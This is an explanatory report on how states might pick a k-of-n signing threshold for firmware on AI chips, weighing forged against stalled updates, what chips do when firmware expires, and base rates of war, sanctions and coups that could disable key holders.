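# Choosing the signing threshold when AI chip key holders may disappear

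## What the signing keys control and how a threshold can fail

Developers train and run advanced AI models on specialised processors called AI chips. These chips depend on firmware, the low-level code that starts the hardware and controls its basic functions. Some researchers have proposed that states use this firmware to enforce international agreements on AI. The states would write agreed limits into it, such as a cap on the computation used to train any one model, and a chip would install a new version only if enough of the states had signed it.

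A holder is a state or other body that controls a signing key or a share of one. In a scheme with a k-of-n threshold, any k of the n holders can approve an update, and a group of at least k holders who sign the same update is a quorum. A high k makes it hard for a few holders under hostile control to impose their own rules. But it also requires more holders to stay available, and states lose equipment, fall out with one another and occasionally cease to exist. No group of states has yet set up such a scheme for AI chips, so anyone choosing k has to reason from proposals, cryptography and the record of other shared keys.

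### Signed firmware

A digital signature relies on a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who needs to check signatures. To sign a file, the signer computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file, and combines that hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't use that key to produce new ones. A valid signature therefore shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the file is safe or sensible.

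Chip makers already use signatures in this way. In Secure Boot, a device checks the signature on its firmware before running it, so an attacker who gets into a data centre cannot simply swap in other code. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has this feature and that it relies on keys fused into the chip at manufacture. Some devices also have rollback protection, which keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects older firmware so that an operator cannot go back to laxer rules.

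The manufacturer normally signs updates for such devices, but the proposals discussed here give that role to a group of states. The chip needs only public keys to check a signature, so an attacker who takes one apart finds nothing that can sign an update and has to target the key holders or bypass the check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common bypass, which no choice of k can prevent: the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that an invalid signature passes.

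### The flexHEG design

In April 2025, a three-part report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, set out a detailed plan for shared control of chip firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor, the guarantee processor, placed between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could inspect data and instructions going to and from the chip, encrypt the data, or stop the chip from working. If anyone broke into the enclosure, a separate mechanism would wipe the secrets inside and, optionally, ruin the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

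The rules would be part of the guarantee processor's firmware. They might limit training computation, restrict where a chip can operate, or require a current licence for very large workloads. Petrie and colleagues leave open who sets them, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. They also suggest that firmware could expire after, say, three months, after which a chip without a fresh update would stop operating or, in some versions, drop to a restrictive set of permissions. Expiry makes missing signatures much more serious for these chips than for an ordinary laptop, which keeps running its old firmware if nobody signs an update.

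In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe putting the approving states' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Their basic configuration has a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, and all of them must sign a change of rules, so k equals n. They treat a lower k as the main alternative but doubt that major states would accept it, because a controlling share of votes could pass a rule that throttles a type of chip used mainly by one country, and that country would want a veto.

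Aarne and Petrie write that such a veto takes n − k votes, which is one too few. If a state controls n − k votes, the other holders still have k, which is enough to pass the update. The blocking minority, the smallest number of absent or refusing holders that stops all signing, is n − k + 1.

### How the chip counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the k-of-n check under the name Algorithm 1. It has four inputs: the proposed firmware, a list of signatures that each carry the name of a supposed signer, a stored table of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k. The guarantee processor then works through these steps:

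1. It computes the hash of the firmware with SHA-256, a standard hash function.
2. It starts an empty set of valid signers.
3. It takes the signatures one at a time. It skips a signature if the named signer is not in the table, or if that signer is already in the set.
4. It checks each remaining signature against the hash, using that signer's public key. If the signature is valid, the signer joins the set.
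5. Once the set contains k signers, it accepts the update. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

The third step checks for repeated names so that k counts different holders. Without this check, one holder could submit the same signature k times.

Petrie and Aarne point out that an accepted firmware update can change the signature check itself, including the table of signers and the logic that counts them, so a quorum can add a holder, remove one or choose a different k. They also suggest that different updates could need different numbers of signatures, with a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a parameter within a fixed range. A working scheme might therefore have several values of k. The one that governs changes to the signer table matters most, because whoever can meet it can rewrite the others.

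The pseudocode has no step for dating or withdrawing a signature. If four of seven holders sign a draft that needs five signatures and the talks then collapse, the draft remains one signature short of validity, perhaps for years, until rollback protection makes its version number obsolete. A holder should therefore sign only a draft that it would be content to see installed much later.

### Separate keys or shares of one key

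Algorithm 1 describes a multisignature, in which each holder has a separate key and the verifier counts valid signatures. The chip has to store n public keys and the number k, which takes little storage. The signatures also show who approved what. Petrie and Aarne regard such evidence as useful, and note that proving a state did *not* sign something would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the state's private key.

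A threshold signature, by contrast, uses one private key, and each holder has only a share of it. The usual construction hides the key as the value at zero of a polynomial of degree k − 1 and gives each holder another point on the curve. Any k points determine the curve and hence the key, while k − 1 points are compatible with every possible key. The holders can sign without pooling their shares. Each uses its share to compute part of the signature, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature, so no party ever learns the private key (Eyal, 2021, *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*).

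With a threshold signature, the chip stores one public key, and Algorithm 1 would run as if there were a single signer, with one entry in the table and k set to 1. The real threshold depends only on how the holders divided the key. An ordinary threshold signature does not reveal which holders took part, so states that want a record of who approved a rule have to keep it themselves.

The two schemes differ most when a holder has to be removed. With a multisignature, a quorum signs firmware that contains a new table, and each chip drops the old holder when it installs that firmware. A chip stored in a warehouse since before the change still counts the old holder's signature. With a threshold signature, the holders reshare the key by drawing a new random curve with the same value at zero and giving each member of the new group a point on it as a share. The public key stays the same, so no chip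 needs an update. Old and new shares cannot be combined to recover the key, but k old shares would still reveal it. In a 5-of-7 scheme, at least three of the seven old shares therefore have to be destroyed beyond recovery so that too few remain to reveal the key. Keys removed from a multisignature pose no such risk to a chip that has installed the new table.

The hardware may determine whether a multisignature or a threshold signature is the better choice. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of small circuits spread across a chip, each of which halts some essential function unless it regularly receives a signed licence. The public keys for checking licences are hardwired into these circuits, partly to prevent misconfiguration after manufacture. No update can change hardwired keys, so resharing a threshold key would be the cleaner way to replace a holder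 on such a chip. The signature algorithm also matters. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that resist quantum computers. A multisignature can use any such algorithm as it stands, whereas a threshold signature needs a joint signing procedure designed for that algorithm.

Under either scheme, a group has to replace missing holders while at least k can still sign. Signing a new table takes k holders, and so does resharing a key in the usual protocols.

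### Forged updates and stalled updates

Engineers divide the requirements on a system like this into safety and liveness. Safety means that no chip accepts an update unless enough legitimate holders approve it. Liveness means that the holders can sign a legitimate update by the time they need it.

With seven holders and a threshold of five, a hostile party needs the use of five shares to forge an update that every chip will accept as genuine. Such an update can lift all the limits or shut down a rival's chips. In the multisignature version, it can also delete the remaining holders from the table, leaving them unable to sign a correction.

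Liveness fails much sooner. If three of the seven holders cannot or will not sign, only four remain, and they cannot approve any update, including a new limit, a security patch, or a replacement for the three. The chips are unaffected until their current firmware expires.

Petrie's list of threats to the off-switch includes the same two. If an attacker destroys every copy of the authorisation key, the chips stop permanently, and if an attacker steals the key, the off-switch is worthless. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places to guard against destruction, and requiring a quorum of independent parties to guard against theft. Each remedy partly undermines the other, because every backup is another copy that could be stolen and every additional required signature is another that may not arrive.

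A single share can go wrong in several ways, which do not all contribute to the same kind of failure. Eyal, who studied how cryptocurrency owners should combine several keys to protect their funds, distinguishes four states of a key by who can use it. The table adds a fifth, withholding, in which a holder can sign but refuses or is forbidden to.

| State of the key | Can the holder sign? | Can an adversary sign? |
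|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | No |
| Lost | No | No |
| Leaked | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen | No | Yes |
| Withheld | Yes, but does not | No |

Capture, in the sense of a hostile party being able to sign with a holder's share, covers both leaked and stolen keys. An adversary can forge an update when

leaked + stolen ≥ k,

and signing stops when

lost + stolen + withheld ≥ n − k + 1.

A stolen share counts both toward the number an adversary needs to forge an update and toward the number of losses that would stop updates. In the 5-of-7 scheme, losing three shares stops all updates. This could happen if a fire destroys one share, a coup hands a second to a hostile government, and a court order forbids a third holder to sign. The hostile government would hold only one share and would need four more to forge an update.

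Leaked keys can leave both the legitimate holders and an adversary able to sign. Eyal counts a wallet as failed when this happens, since the owner and the thief would compete to get their transactions through first. With chips, the legitimate holders and the adversary could each rush out a new table of signers, and different data centres might end up with different tables.

Eyal's model leaves out withholding because it assumes a single owner who wants to spend the money and will use any available key. A state has its own interests. It may sign a security patch one day and refuse a new training limit the next, so withholding depends on the update as well as the holder, and it can end overnight. Withholding may also be what the threshold is meant to allow. If three holders refuse an abusive rule, the scheme is working as intended, and refusal is a failure only when the parties needed the update.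 Aarne and Petrie describe a worse possibility, in which a state that has secretly bypassed the mechanism on its own chips refuses to sign anything further and lets everyone else's chips lock down. They also mention the opposite view, that it might be desirable for each major party to be able to halt AI development. Choosing k means taking a position on that dispute, even if the treaty does not mention it.

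### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

Multilateral signing is still a proposal. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance and placed multiparty cryptographic control in the lowest of four categories, "speculative". It had no prototype, and the open questions included what to do when a signatory does not respond. Ansari was assessing approval of individual training runs, but joint signing of firmware raises the same problem. Off-switches built into the chip ranked one category higher, as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Time is also short for flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027, but estimated that chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones at the frontier, starting from when a manufacturer begins work.

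*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches and three include firmware-based licensing. One includes both, so six of the eight include at least one. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not disputes over sovereignty, which include the question of who holds the keys. Petrie also leaves the choice of authorising parties outside the scope of the off-switch design.

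Some verification research is moving away from the AI chip altogether. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that security is hardest to achieve when the same chip runs a workload and verifies it, because improving security may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores recording a cluster's traffic with separate equipment, much of it available off the shelf. If this works, states could check one another's conduct without sharing control of chip firmware, though recording traffic would reveal violations rather than prevent them.

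Official interest has focused on shutdown powers and chip tracking. A bipartisan US bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or full shutdown of the most powerful models, according to James's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (2026). Another US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. It was under consideration for the annual defence bill in mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

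In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The government statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention chip keys. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI but did not explain how that would work. None of these measures would give a second state a key to anyone's chips.

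## Deciding what the chips do when too few holders sign

A 5-of-7 scheme can't approve updates once three holders are missing. How much this matters depends on what a chip does when its firmware expires and no valid replacement has arrived. If the chip keeps running, the states lose the power to change its rules, and few people may notice. If it stops, the owners of every chip in the scheme lose their AI computing at about the same time. A designer has to settle this default before choosing the threshold k, because a high k makes it more likely that too few holders will sign, and the default determines how much harm that does.

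Chip-governance proposals offer four defaults. A chip can keep running its current firmware, lock down, fall back to a restrictive baseline ruleset, or continue only if a smaller group of holders extends the current firmware's life.

### Keeping the old firmware

Personal computers generally keep running when their security certificates expire. The certificates behind Secure Boot on Windows machines date from 2011 and began to expire in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a machine that misses the replacements starts normally and still installs ordinary Windows updates, but it can't receive new protections for the early stages of start-up, including fixes for newly discovered flaws. It therefore becomes less secure as attackers find new methods.

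For AI chips, this default means that a failed quorum does little harm in the short run, but it lets operators decline any update they dislike. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient if the chips only provide evidence of how operators used them, since the evidence shows which rules applied, but not if the chips have to enforce new rules. States could demand proof of the installed version and punish operators that fall behind, but Aarne and Petrie describe a loophole whether or not the chips have rollback protection. An operator whose chips lack it can prove that it has installed the new version and then secretly return to the old one. If the chips do have rollback protection, a state can delay its own installation until the others have updated, and is then the only one still able to break the new rules.

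If updates are optional, rules can become looser but not stricter, because operators install only the updates that give them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie think this could suit a regime that starts out very strict, perhaps after a serious accident, and then adds exceptions over time. It would also protect operators from abusive future rules. In many cases, though, states would want to start with lenient rules and tighten them as evidence of danger came in, which optional updates would prevent.

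### Locking down at expiry

The three-month expiry in the flexHEG design forces operators to adopt new rules. An onboard clock measures the firmware's lifetime, and the chip locks down if it has no newer version when that lifetime ends. Each update specifies its own lifetime. Aarne and Petrie suggest about one month for the earliest versions, so that bug fixes arrive quickly, and longer once the firmware is stable.

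The time left before the current firmware expires gives the holders a chance to repair a broken quorum, but it also lets operators ignore a new rule. If the holders sign a new version every r days and each version lasts L days, chips that keep up to date always have at least L − r days left. If L is 90 and the holders renew just as each version expires, a quorum that fails at a random time leaves 45 days for repairs on average, and possibly none. Renewing every 30 days guarantees at least 60 days for repairs, but also gives operators at least 60 days to ignore each new rule.

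Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which the chip needs a periodic licence, and each licence states the oldest firmware version that it permits. Licences can arrive by any channel, so chips without an internet connection can still receive them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a licence that covers an amount of computation rather than a period of time. An idle chip then uses none of its allowance, which extends the time available after a failed quorum. But operators could also secretly save up usage, a risk that Petrie and Aarne raise for any clock that counts a chip's working cycles.

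The off-switch that Petrie proposes leaves much less time to recover. Its licences might last for days, which is enough to repair a network link or carry a licence in on a storage device, but hardly enough for several states to replace a missing holder. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. And since each licence has to match a random number the chip has just generated, the holders can't sign a stock of licences in advance. If too few holders can sign, a power cut could therefore stop a data centre immediately.

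Accidental lockdowns have already happened in consumer products. On 3 May 2019, a certificate that Mozilla used to sign Firefox add-ons expired, and almost all add-ons stopped working for millions of users. According to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019), Mozilla expected the expiry and had already generated a replacement certificate, but had not foreseen the consequences.

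An expired certificate also disabled second-generation Chromecasts, Google's devices for playing video on a television, from around 9 March 2025. CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there’s a catch* reports that the devices had to stay online to receive the repair. According to 9to5Google's *Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can’t Cast in ‘Untrusted’ outage* (2025), new firmware was rolling out on 14 March, but owners who had reset their devices needed an app that was not widely available until 19 March. Recovery took up to ten days even though a single company held the keys and wanted to use them. If too few holders signed, the states would first have to find enough signatures, and some sites would then have to bring the update in by hand. The locked chips would still have to be able to check and install the update, so a lockdown should stop the AI workload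 but leave the update process running.

Lockdown also has political drawbacks. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that kill switches create single points of failure. Supporters of chip tracking do not defend them either, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses that the US tracking bill explicitly forbids them. Ansari expects many states to reject a centralized remote shutdown power, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how to require several jurisdictions to agree on a shutdown.

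A high k would not provide that protection. When chips stop by default, states must agree to keep them running, so a few absences are enough to shut them down. Aarne and Petrie instead suggest letting a chip run with an operating licence from any one of several major states, so it would stop only if all of them refused.

### Falling back to a baseline ruleset

A chip could also keep some of its functions after its licence expires. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, a US research organisation, in which the chip then drops to 1% of its computing performance. This would do little to keep services running, since a service that had needed one chip would now need a hundred.

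Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline ruleset that restricts what the chip may compute rather than how fast. A chip could run anything if it can confirm that it belongs to a small cluster with little bandwidth to the outside world, because malicious actors could obtain a similar amount of unrestricted hardware anyway. Larger clusters could run workloads that authorities have signed as safe, such as answering queries with an approved model and its safeguards. Most chips that serve users might operate under the baseline all the time, so only developers of new models would need a licence.

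This would make a failed quorum far less serious. Aarne and Petrie think that a baseline covering most uses other than research could make lifetime extensions unnecessary. It could also make states more willing to accept a k-of-n rule, since a state that disliked a new ruleset could let its firmware expire and operate under the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being excluded from frontier research indefinitely.

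The main difficulty is that nobody can reliably correct a mistake in the baseline. Petrie and Aarne point out that users can choose not to install a fix for a security flaw. A model that the authorities irrevocably approved may also turn out to be dangerous years later. The right level is hard to set too, because a generous baseline leaves the agreement with little force, while a very strict one is almost the same as lockdown. If each state could approve its own workloads, it could exempt itself from the agreement. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

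### Letting a smaller group extend the firmware

In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, all approvers must sign a change of rules. The current version expires, but a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can postpone the expiry without changing the version's content.

Aarne and Petrie want unanimity so that new rules reflect a real consensus about risk rather than one group's political goals. But unanimity lets the approver most tolerant of risk limit how strict the rules can be, and a larger group is likely to include a more tolerant member. Larger groups also take longer to agree, which is a drawback because AI develops quickly.

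Without extensions, requiring every approver to sign before a deadline would let any one of them threaten to lock down all the chips. Shortly before the deadline, it could refuse to sign unless the others made a large concession. The threat would be most credible from a state that had secretly bypassed the mechanism on its own chips, since it would lose nothing in a lockdown.

A simple game in Aarne and Petrie's report helps to show how serious this is. Two blocs can keep an agreement, which is worth 1 to each, or break it and start an AI race. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it or ending in catastrophe is worth 0. If c is the probability of catastrophe and p is the chance that the first bloc to break the agreement wins a race that avoids catastrophe, breaking the agreement pays when

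W(1 − c)p > 1.

With W at 1.5 and c at 10%, this requires p to be above about 0.74. Aarne and Petrie expect p to stay close to 0.5 if the other bloc can detect the breach and respond quickly. But p might well exceed 0.74 for a bloc that had bypassed the rules on its own chips and could disable its rival's by withholding one signature.

Extensions weaken this threat. If any e of the n holders can extend the current firmware, the chips stop only when at least n − e + 1 holders are missing or refuse. In a 5-of-7 scheme with e set to 4, updates become impossible when three holders are missing, but the chips keep running until a fourth is missing too. With e set to 1, all seven would have to be missing.

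However, a low e allows a different abuse. Suppose new evidence of danger leads all approvers to sign a stricter update, but one of them also signs an extension of the old version and gives it only to certain data centres on its own territory. Those chips keep running under the old rules with a valid signature and receive no notice that a newer version exists. The cheating state gains an advantage because everyone else is bound by stricter limits.

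Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, which states could combine. The simplest is to require more approvers for an extension. This makes secret extensions harder but hostage-taking easier. If an extension needs e of the n holders, then e holders can abuse it and n − e + 1 can block it, so the two numbers always add up to n + 1. Under a majority rule among three large blocs, for example, two could secretly extend old firmware, or refuse an extension to make demands of the third.

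States could also require chips to prove remotely which version they are running, with rollback protection to stop them from returning to an older one. This works only for chips that someone can check. A state could move some chips to a secret data centre and report them as lost in transit.

The most ambitious remedy puts each approver's private key inside a separate guarantee processor. That device would record everything it signed, attach a serial number or time stamp to each signature, and block conflicting ones. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. A backup copy with a separate record could sign an extension that the original had blocked, so approvers would need to keep the records of all copies synchronized or go without backups and accept a greater risk of losing keys.

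### Accepting a veto over the industry

Aarne and Petrie also consider leaving the hostage-taking power in place. Advanced AI could affect everyone, and perhaps whether humanity survives, so it may be right to let development continue only while all the major parties consent. A group that could halt development might also use that power to get a fairer share of the benefits or higher safety standards. The idea is most practical if states can separate chips used for research and development from chips that serve users. The veto would then apply only to the research chips. A baseline ruleset would keep the other chips running but prevent their use for research.

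Under this argument, a missing signature counts as a decision, but a chip can't distinguish a state's refusal to sign from the loss of its key in a fire. If every approver has a veto, one lost key can halt research everywhere, and negotiation can't restore the key. A signed objection would show that a state had refused, but operators could block it from reaching their chips. Petrie's off-switch depends on regular approval because no one can reliably send a stop signal to a chip whose owner controls what it receives.

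### A quorum that fails on day 20

An example shows how the defaults differ. Suppose seven holders use a threshold of five, and every chip installs firmware with a 90-day lifetime on day 0. On day 20 a third holder drops out, leaving four who can sign. On day 40 researchers find a flaw in the firmware that lets operators hide part of a training run.

The designers' choice of default makes no difference until day 90. Until then, a data centre keeps training models and a hospital's AI service keeps reading scans as normal. The flaw is already causing trouble, though, because the four remaining holders can write a patch but can't authorise it. If they circulate the draft to get a fifth signature, they also show other states how to exploit the flaw.

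If the default is to keep the old firmware, the data centre continues its training run after day 90 under rules that nobody can change. Under lockdown the run stops, and the owner can't simply rent chips elsewhere, because all the other chips in the scheme have stopped too. Under a baseline ruleset the run also has to stop, but the data centre can use its chips to serve approved models. If extending the firmware takes four signatures, all four remaining holders have to sign by day 90. A 90-day extension would keep the run going until day 180, but a single refusal would cause a lockdown.

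The hospital has done nothing the treaty was meant to prevent, yet under lockdown it loses its service on the same day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that unplugging a whole data centre harms other users if important non-AI computing shares the site, and recommends keeping the two apart. Separating them wouldn't help the hospital, because its service runs on AI chips. It would need chips with a suitable baseline. Even then, if it rents capacity in a large data centre, the exemption for small clusters won't apply, and the hospital can keep its service only if the authorities have approved its model. If approvals require the same five signatures, the hospital can't switch to a new model after day 20. The service continues if the chips keep their old firmware or the four holders extend it.

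The flaw stays open indefinitely if the chips keep their old firmware. The four holders who can extend the old firmware must choose between another 90 days with a known flaw and a shutdown of the whole industry. Lockdown closes the flaw by stopping the chips, unless the flaw also lets operators bypass the expiry check, in which case only the honest operators stop. A baseline ruleset helps only if the chips no longer use the flawed code when running it.

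Suppose one of the missing holders returns on day 120 and the group signs the patch. Locked chips will receive it fastest, because their owners urgently want to restart them. Under an extension, operators can wait until day 180 to install it. Developers restricted to the baseline will install the patch to resume their work, but users who are content with the baseline may not bother. If chips can keep running the old firmware, operators who were exploiting the flaw have a strong incentive not to install the patch. If nobody returns and the keys are lost for good, lockdown is permanent.

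### How the default changes the cost of each failure

The default also affects how much damage a forged update can do. Expiry limits the damage only if hardware or code that no update can alter sets a maximum lifetime. Each update specifies its own lifetime, so without that maximum a forger could choose a hundred years. Likewise, if no update can change a baseline, a forger can't take away the computing it guarantees, though the forger can still lift the limits on everything else.

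An operator that wants laxer rules will install a forged update that loosens them. Few operators would install one that disables their own chips, unless the legitimate key holders could no longer offer a valid alternative before the deadline.

If the chips keep running when too few holders sign, a designer can tolerate a high k, because a failed quorum then causes harm slowly. If the chips lock down instead, the design needs a lower k, or a high k for rule changes and a low threshold for extensions. The table describes the drawbacks in words because assigning numbers to them makes sense only after the default is chosen.

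| Default when firmware expires | Cost of a safety failure (forged update) | Cost of a liveness failure (too few signatures) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old firmware | Operators who want laxer rules can install the forgery and keep it indefinitely. Others can ignore it. | Services continue, but the rules freeze and flaws stay open. |
| Lock down | A forger can lift the limits. If the legitimate holders can't sign an alternative, operators must accept the forgery or lose their chips. | All chips stop, including those that hospitals use. A state that has bypassed the mechanism gains a large advantage. |
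| Fall back to a baseline ruleset | A forger can lift the limits, but operators who reject the forgery keep the baseline. | Frontier development stops. Small clusters and approved workloads continue, along with any flaws in the baseline. |
| Continue if a smaller group extends | A forger can lift the limits. An adversary with only enough shares to extend can keep outdated or flawed firmware in use. | Services continue under frozen rules while enough holders sign extensions. After that, the chips lock down. |

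## Estimating how states lose, withhold or surrender a key share

The default at expiry determines how serious a failed quorum is. To choose k, a designer also needs to know how often holders drop out, how long they stay out, and whether an adversary becomes able to use their shares. No state has held a share of a chip-signing key, so estimates have to come from events that would probably disable or compromise one, such as wars, coups and sanctions.

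The duration of interruptions matters as much as their frequency. A holder with a 1% chance each year of a six-year interruption is unavailable about 6% of the time. A holder with a 10% chance each year of a two-week interruption is unavailable only about 0.4% of the time, and a 90-day firmware lifetime may well outlast the interruption.

### War and conquest

A war can destroy a signing device and the key share on it, or cut a government off from its device for weeks. An occupying enemy may be able to sign in the holder's place. Outsiders cannot see whether a device in a bunker survived, and a government under attack has good reason not to tell them.

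The best data are on outright conquest. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, counts a state as dead when it formally gives up control of its foreign policy to another state. A key holder that died this way would in effect be captured, since the other state would decide what to sign. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average. There were roughly 65 states then, about a third as many as now, so each faced a yearly risk of about 0.5%. About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, but this can take more than a century, as it did for Poland, which its neighbours had divided among themselves by 1795.

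Fazal (2004) found in *State Death in the International System* that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945. Her later article mentions North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam, Iraq's short-lived conquest of Kuwait, and the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, an analysis of coup data, reports over 12,000 country-years worldwide since 1950, counting each country once for each year observed. Those four cases in 12,000 country-years come to about 0.03% per country per year.

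That fall probably overstates how much safer a key would be today, because the norm against conquest protects borders better than it protects governments. Fazal notes that the Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956 without claiming territory, and that Vietnam set up a puppet government in Cambodia after invading in 1978. A puppet government can sign whatever its patron wants, even if the country's borders don't change.

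States can also collapse without being conquered. In *How States Die*, Lemke counts any populated territory controlled by state-like bodies as a state, recognised or not, and dates Somalia's death to 1991. No other state had taken over Somalia's foreign policy, so the collapse doesn't fit Fazal's definition. It would still be a serious failure for a key scheme, since nobody would have clear authority to sign and any armed group might take the device.

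For wars short of conquest, the estimated rate depends heavily on which wars are counted. The United States fought in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but none of these wars stopped its government from functioning at home, so counting all its wars would greatly overstate the risk to its share. The Center for Systemic Peace, a research group that tracks political violence, lists wars by the states directly involved and scores the damage to the affected societies from 1 to 10. A designer could use this list to count only the wars that badly damaged a technologically advanced state. The designer would have to decide which states are advanced and how much damage would interrupt signing, and with so few cases, those decisions would largely determine the estimate.

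### Sanctions

Sanctions may bar other parties from working with a key holder, even if the holder still has its share and is willing to sign. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. The developers could still do the work, but the project had concluded that it could not keep them in that role.

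A chip scheme could have the same problem, and the type of signature affects how severe it is. With a multisignature, a sanctioned state can publish its signature and the chips will count it. A threshold signature generally requires the signers to exchange messages, which a cautious government lawyer might treat as a prohibited service. Sanctions could also stop a manufacturer from repairing or replacing the state's signing device, so a withheld share might eventually be lost. The sanctioned state may also retaliate by refusing to sign anything.

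Because governments announce sanctions, outsiders can usually tell that the share is withheld rather than lost, but they can't tell for how long. A useful base rate would count only sanctions that forbid official dealings or technology transfers between likely holders, since travel bans on a few officials wouldn't interfere with signing. Without such a count, the rate is a matter of judgement. The parties could lower it with little effort by writing an exemption for signing and maintenance into the treaty and their own sanctions laws.

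### Coups

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state's elite to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The definition leaves out plots, popular uprisings, foreign invasions and self-coups, in which leaders illegally extend their own power. Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts in 94 states, and 227 of the attempts succeeded.

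*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* lists 491 coups since 1950, including failed ones, and covers 12,000 country-years. That is about 4% per country per year for attempts and, since about half succeeded, about 2% for successful coups. The rate has fallen since the 1960s. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports four or five coups or attempts a year after 2010, or a little over 2% per country per year with nearly 200 countries. But the decline has not been steady. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions to their data, so these figures may change.

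Whether to use attempts or successes depends on the type of failure. Successes are the better guide to long disputes over who holds a share. For forged updates, the seven-day cutoff is too long, because signing a file takes seconds. The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup deposed President Gorbachev for three days, and Benin's government regained full control a day after soldiers announced a takeover in December 2025, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*. Both attempts failed, but either might have given the plotters time to sign an update or copy a share. A copied share would remain unsafe after the old government returned. The 4% rate for attempts is therefore closer to the risk of capture, although still too high, since many plotters would never get near the signing device.

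### Why worldwide averages mislead

The worldwide rate is an average across countries, many of them unlike the states likely to hold chip keys. Powell and Thyne place 169 of the 457 coup attempts in Africa, 145 in the Americas and only 12 in Europe, where four succeeded. If Europe had about 35 states over the period, the yearly rate per state was roughly 0.6% for attempts, about a seventh of the world rate, and 0.2% for successes, about a tenth of the world rate.

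Applying the European rate to every chip power would be a mistake. South Korea makes a large share of the world's memory chips, and in December 2024 its president declared martial law, then lifted it within hours after parliament voted against him. A narrow definition of a coup excludes self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes power. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois counts them, along with conspiracies. Its February 2026 dataset contains 1,161 events since the Second World War, including one in the United States on 6 January 2021, which the center codes as both a dissident coup and a self-coup. A self-coup may be especially awkward for the other key holders, because the leader still controls the key but no longer answers to the same constitution.

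Wealth and power offer only limited protection against conquest. Fazal found only a weak relationship between a state's power and its survival, while buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to lose their independence. Fazal singles out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, as a particular concern. An average conquest rate for all states since 1945 would hide that risk almost completely.

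Looking only at the chip powers doesn't solve the problem, because there are too few of them. Suppose that none of seven candidate holders has had a successful coup in 50 years, which makes 350 state-years without one. A standard statistical rule then puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval at about 3 ÷ 350, or 0.9% a year, which is nearly half the world rate. Even that limit assumes that the seven states share one constant risk. A designer should therefore treat a clean record as evidence that the rate is low, but shouldn't assume it is zero.

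### When outsiders disagree about who governs

A coup is the hardest case to classify. The ousted government may regard its share as lost because it can no longer sign, while its foreign allies may regard the share as captured. The new government and its allies may see no failure, only a change of officials. The table applies Eyal's four states of a key and shows how the classification depends on which government an outsider recognises.

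| Who can use the share after the coup | View of states that recognise the new government | View of states that recognise the ousted government |
|---|---|---|
| The new government only | Safe | Stolen |
| Ousted officials only | Stolen | Safe |
| Both | Leaked | Leaked |
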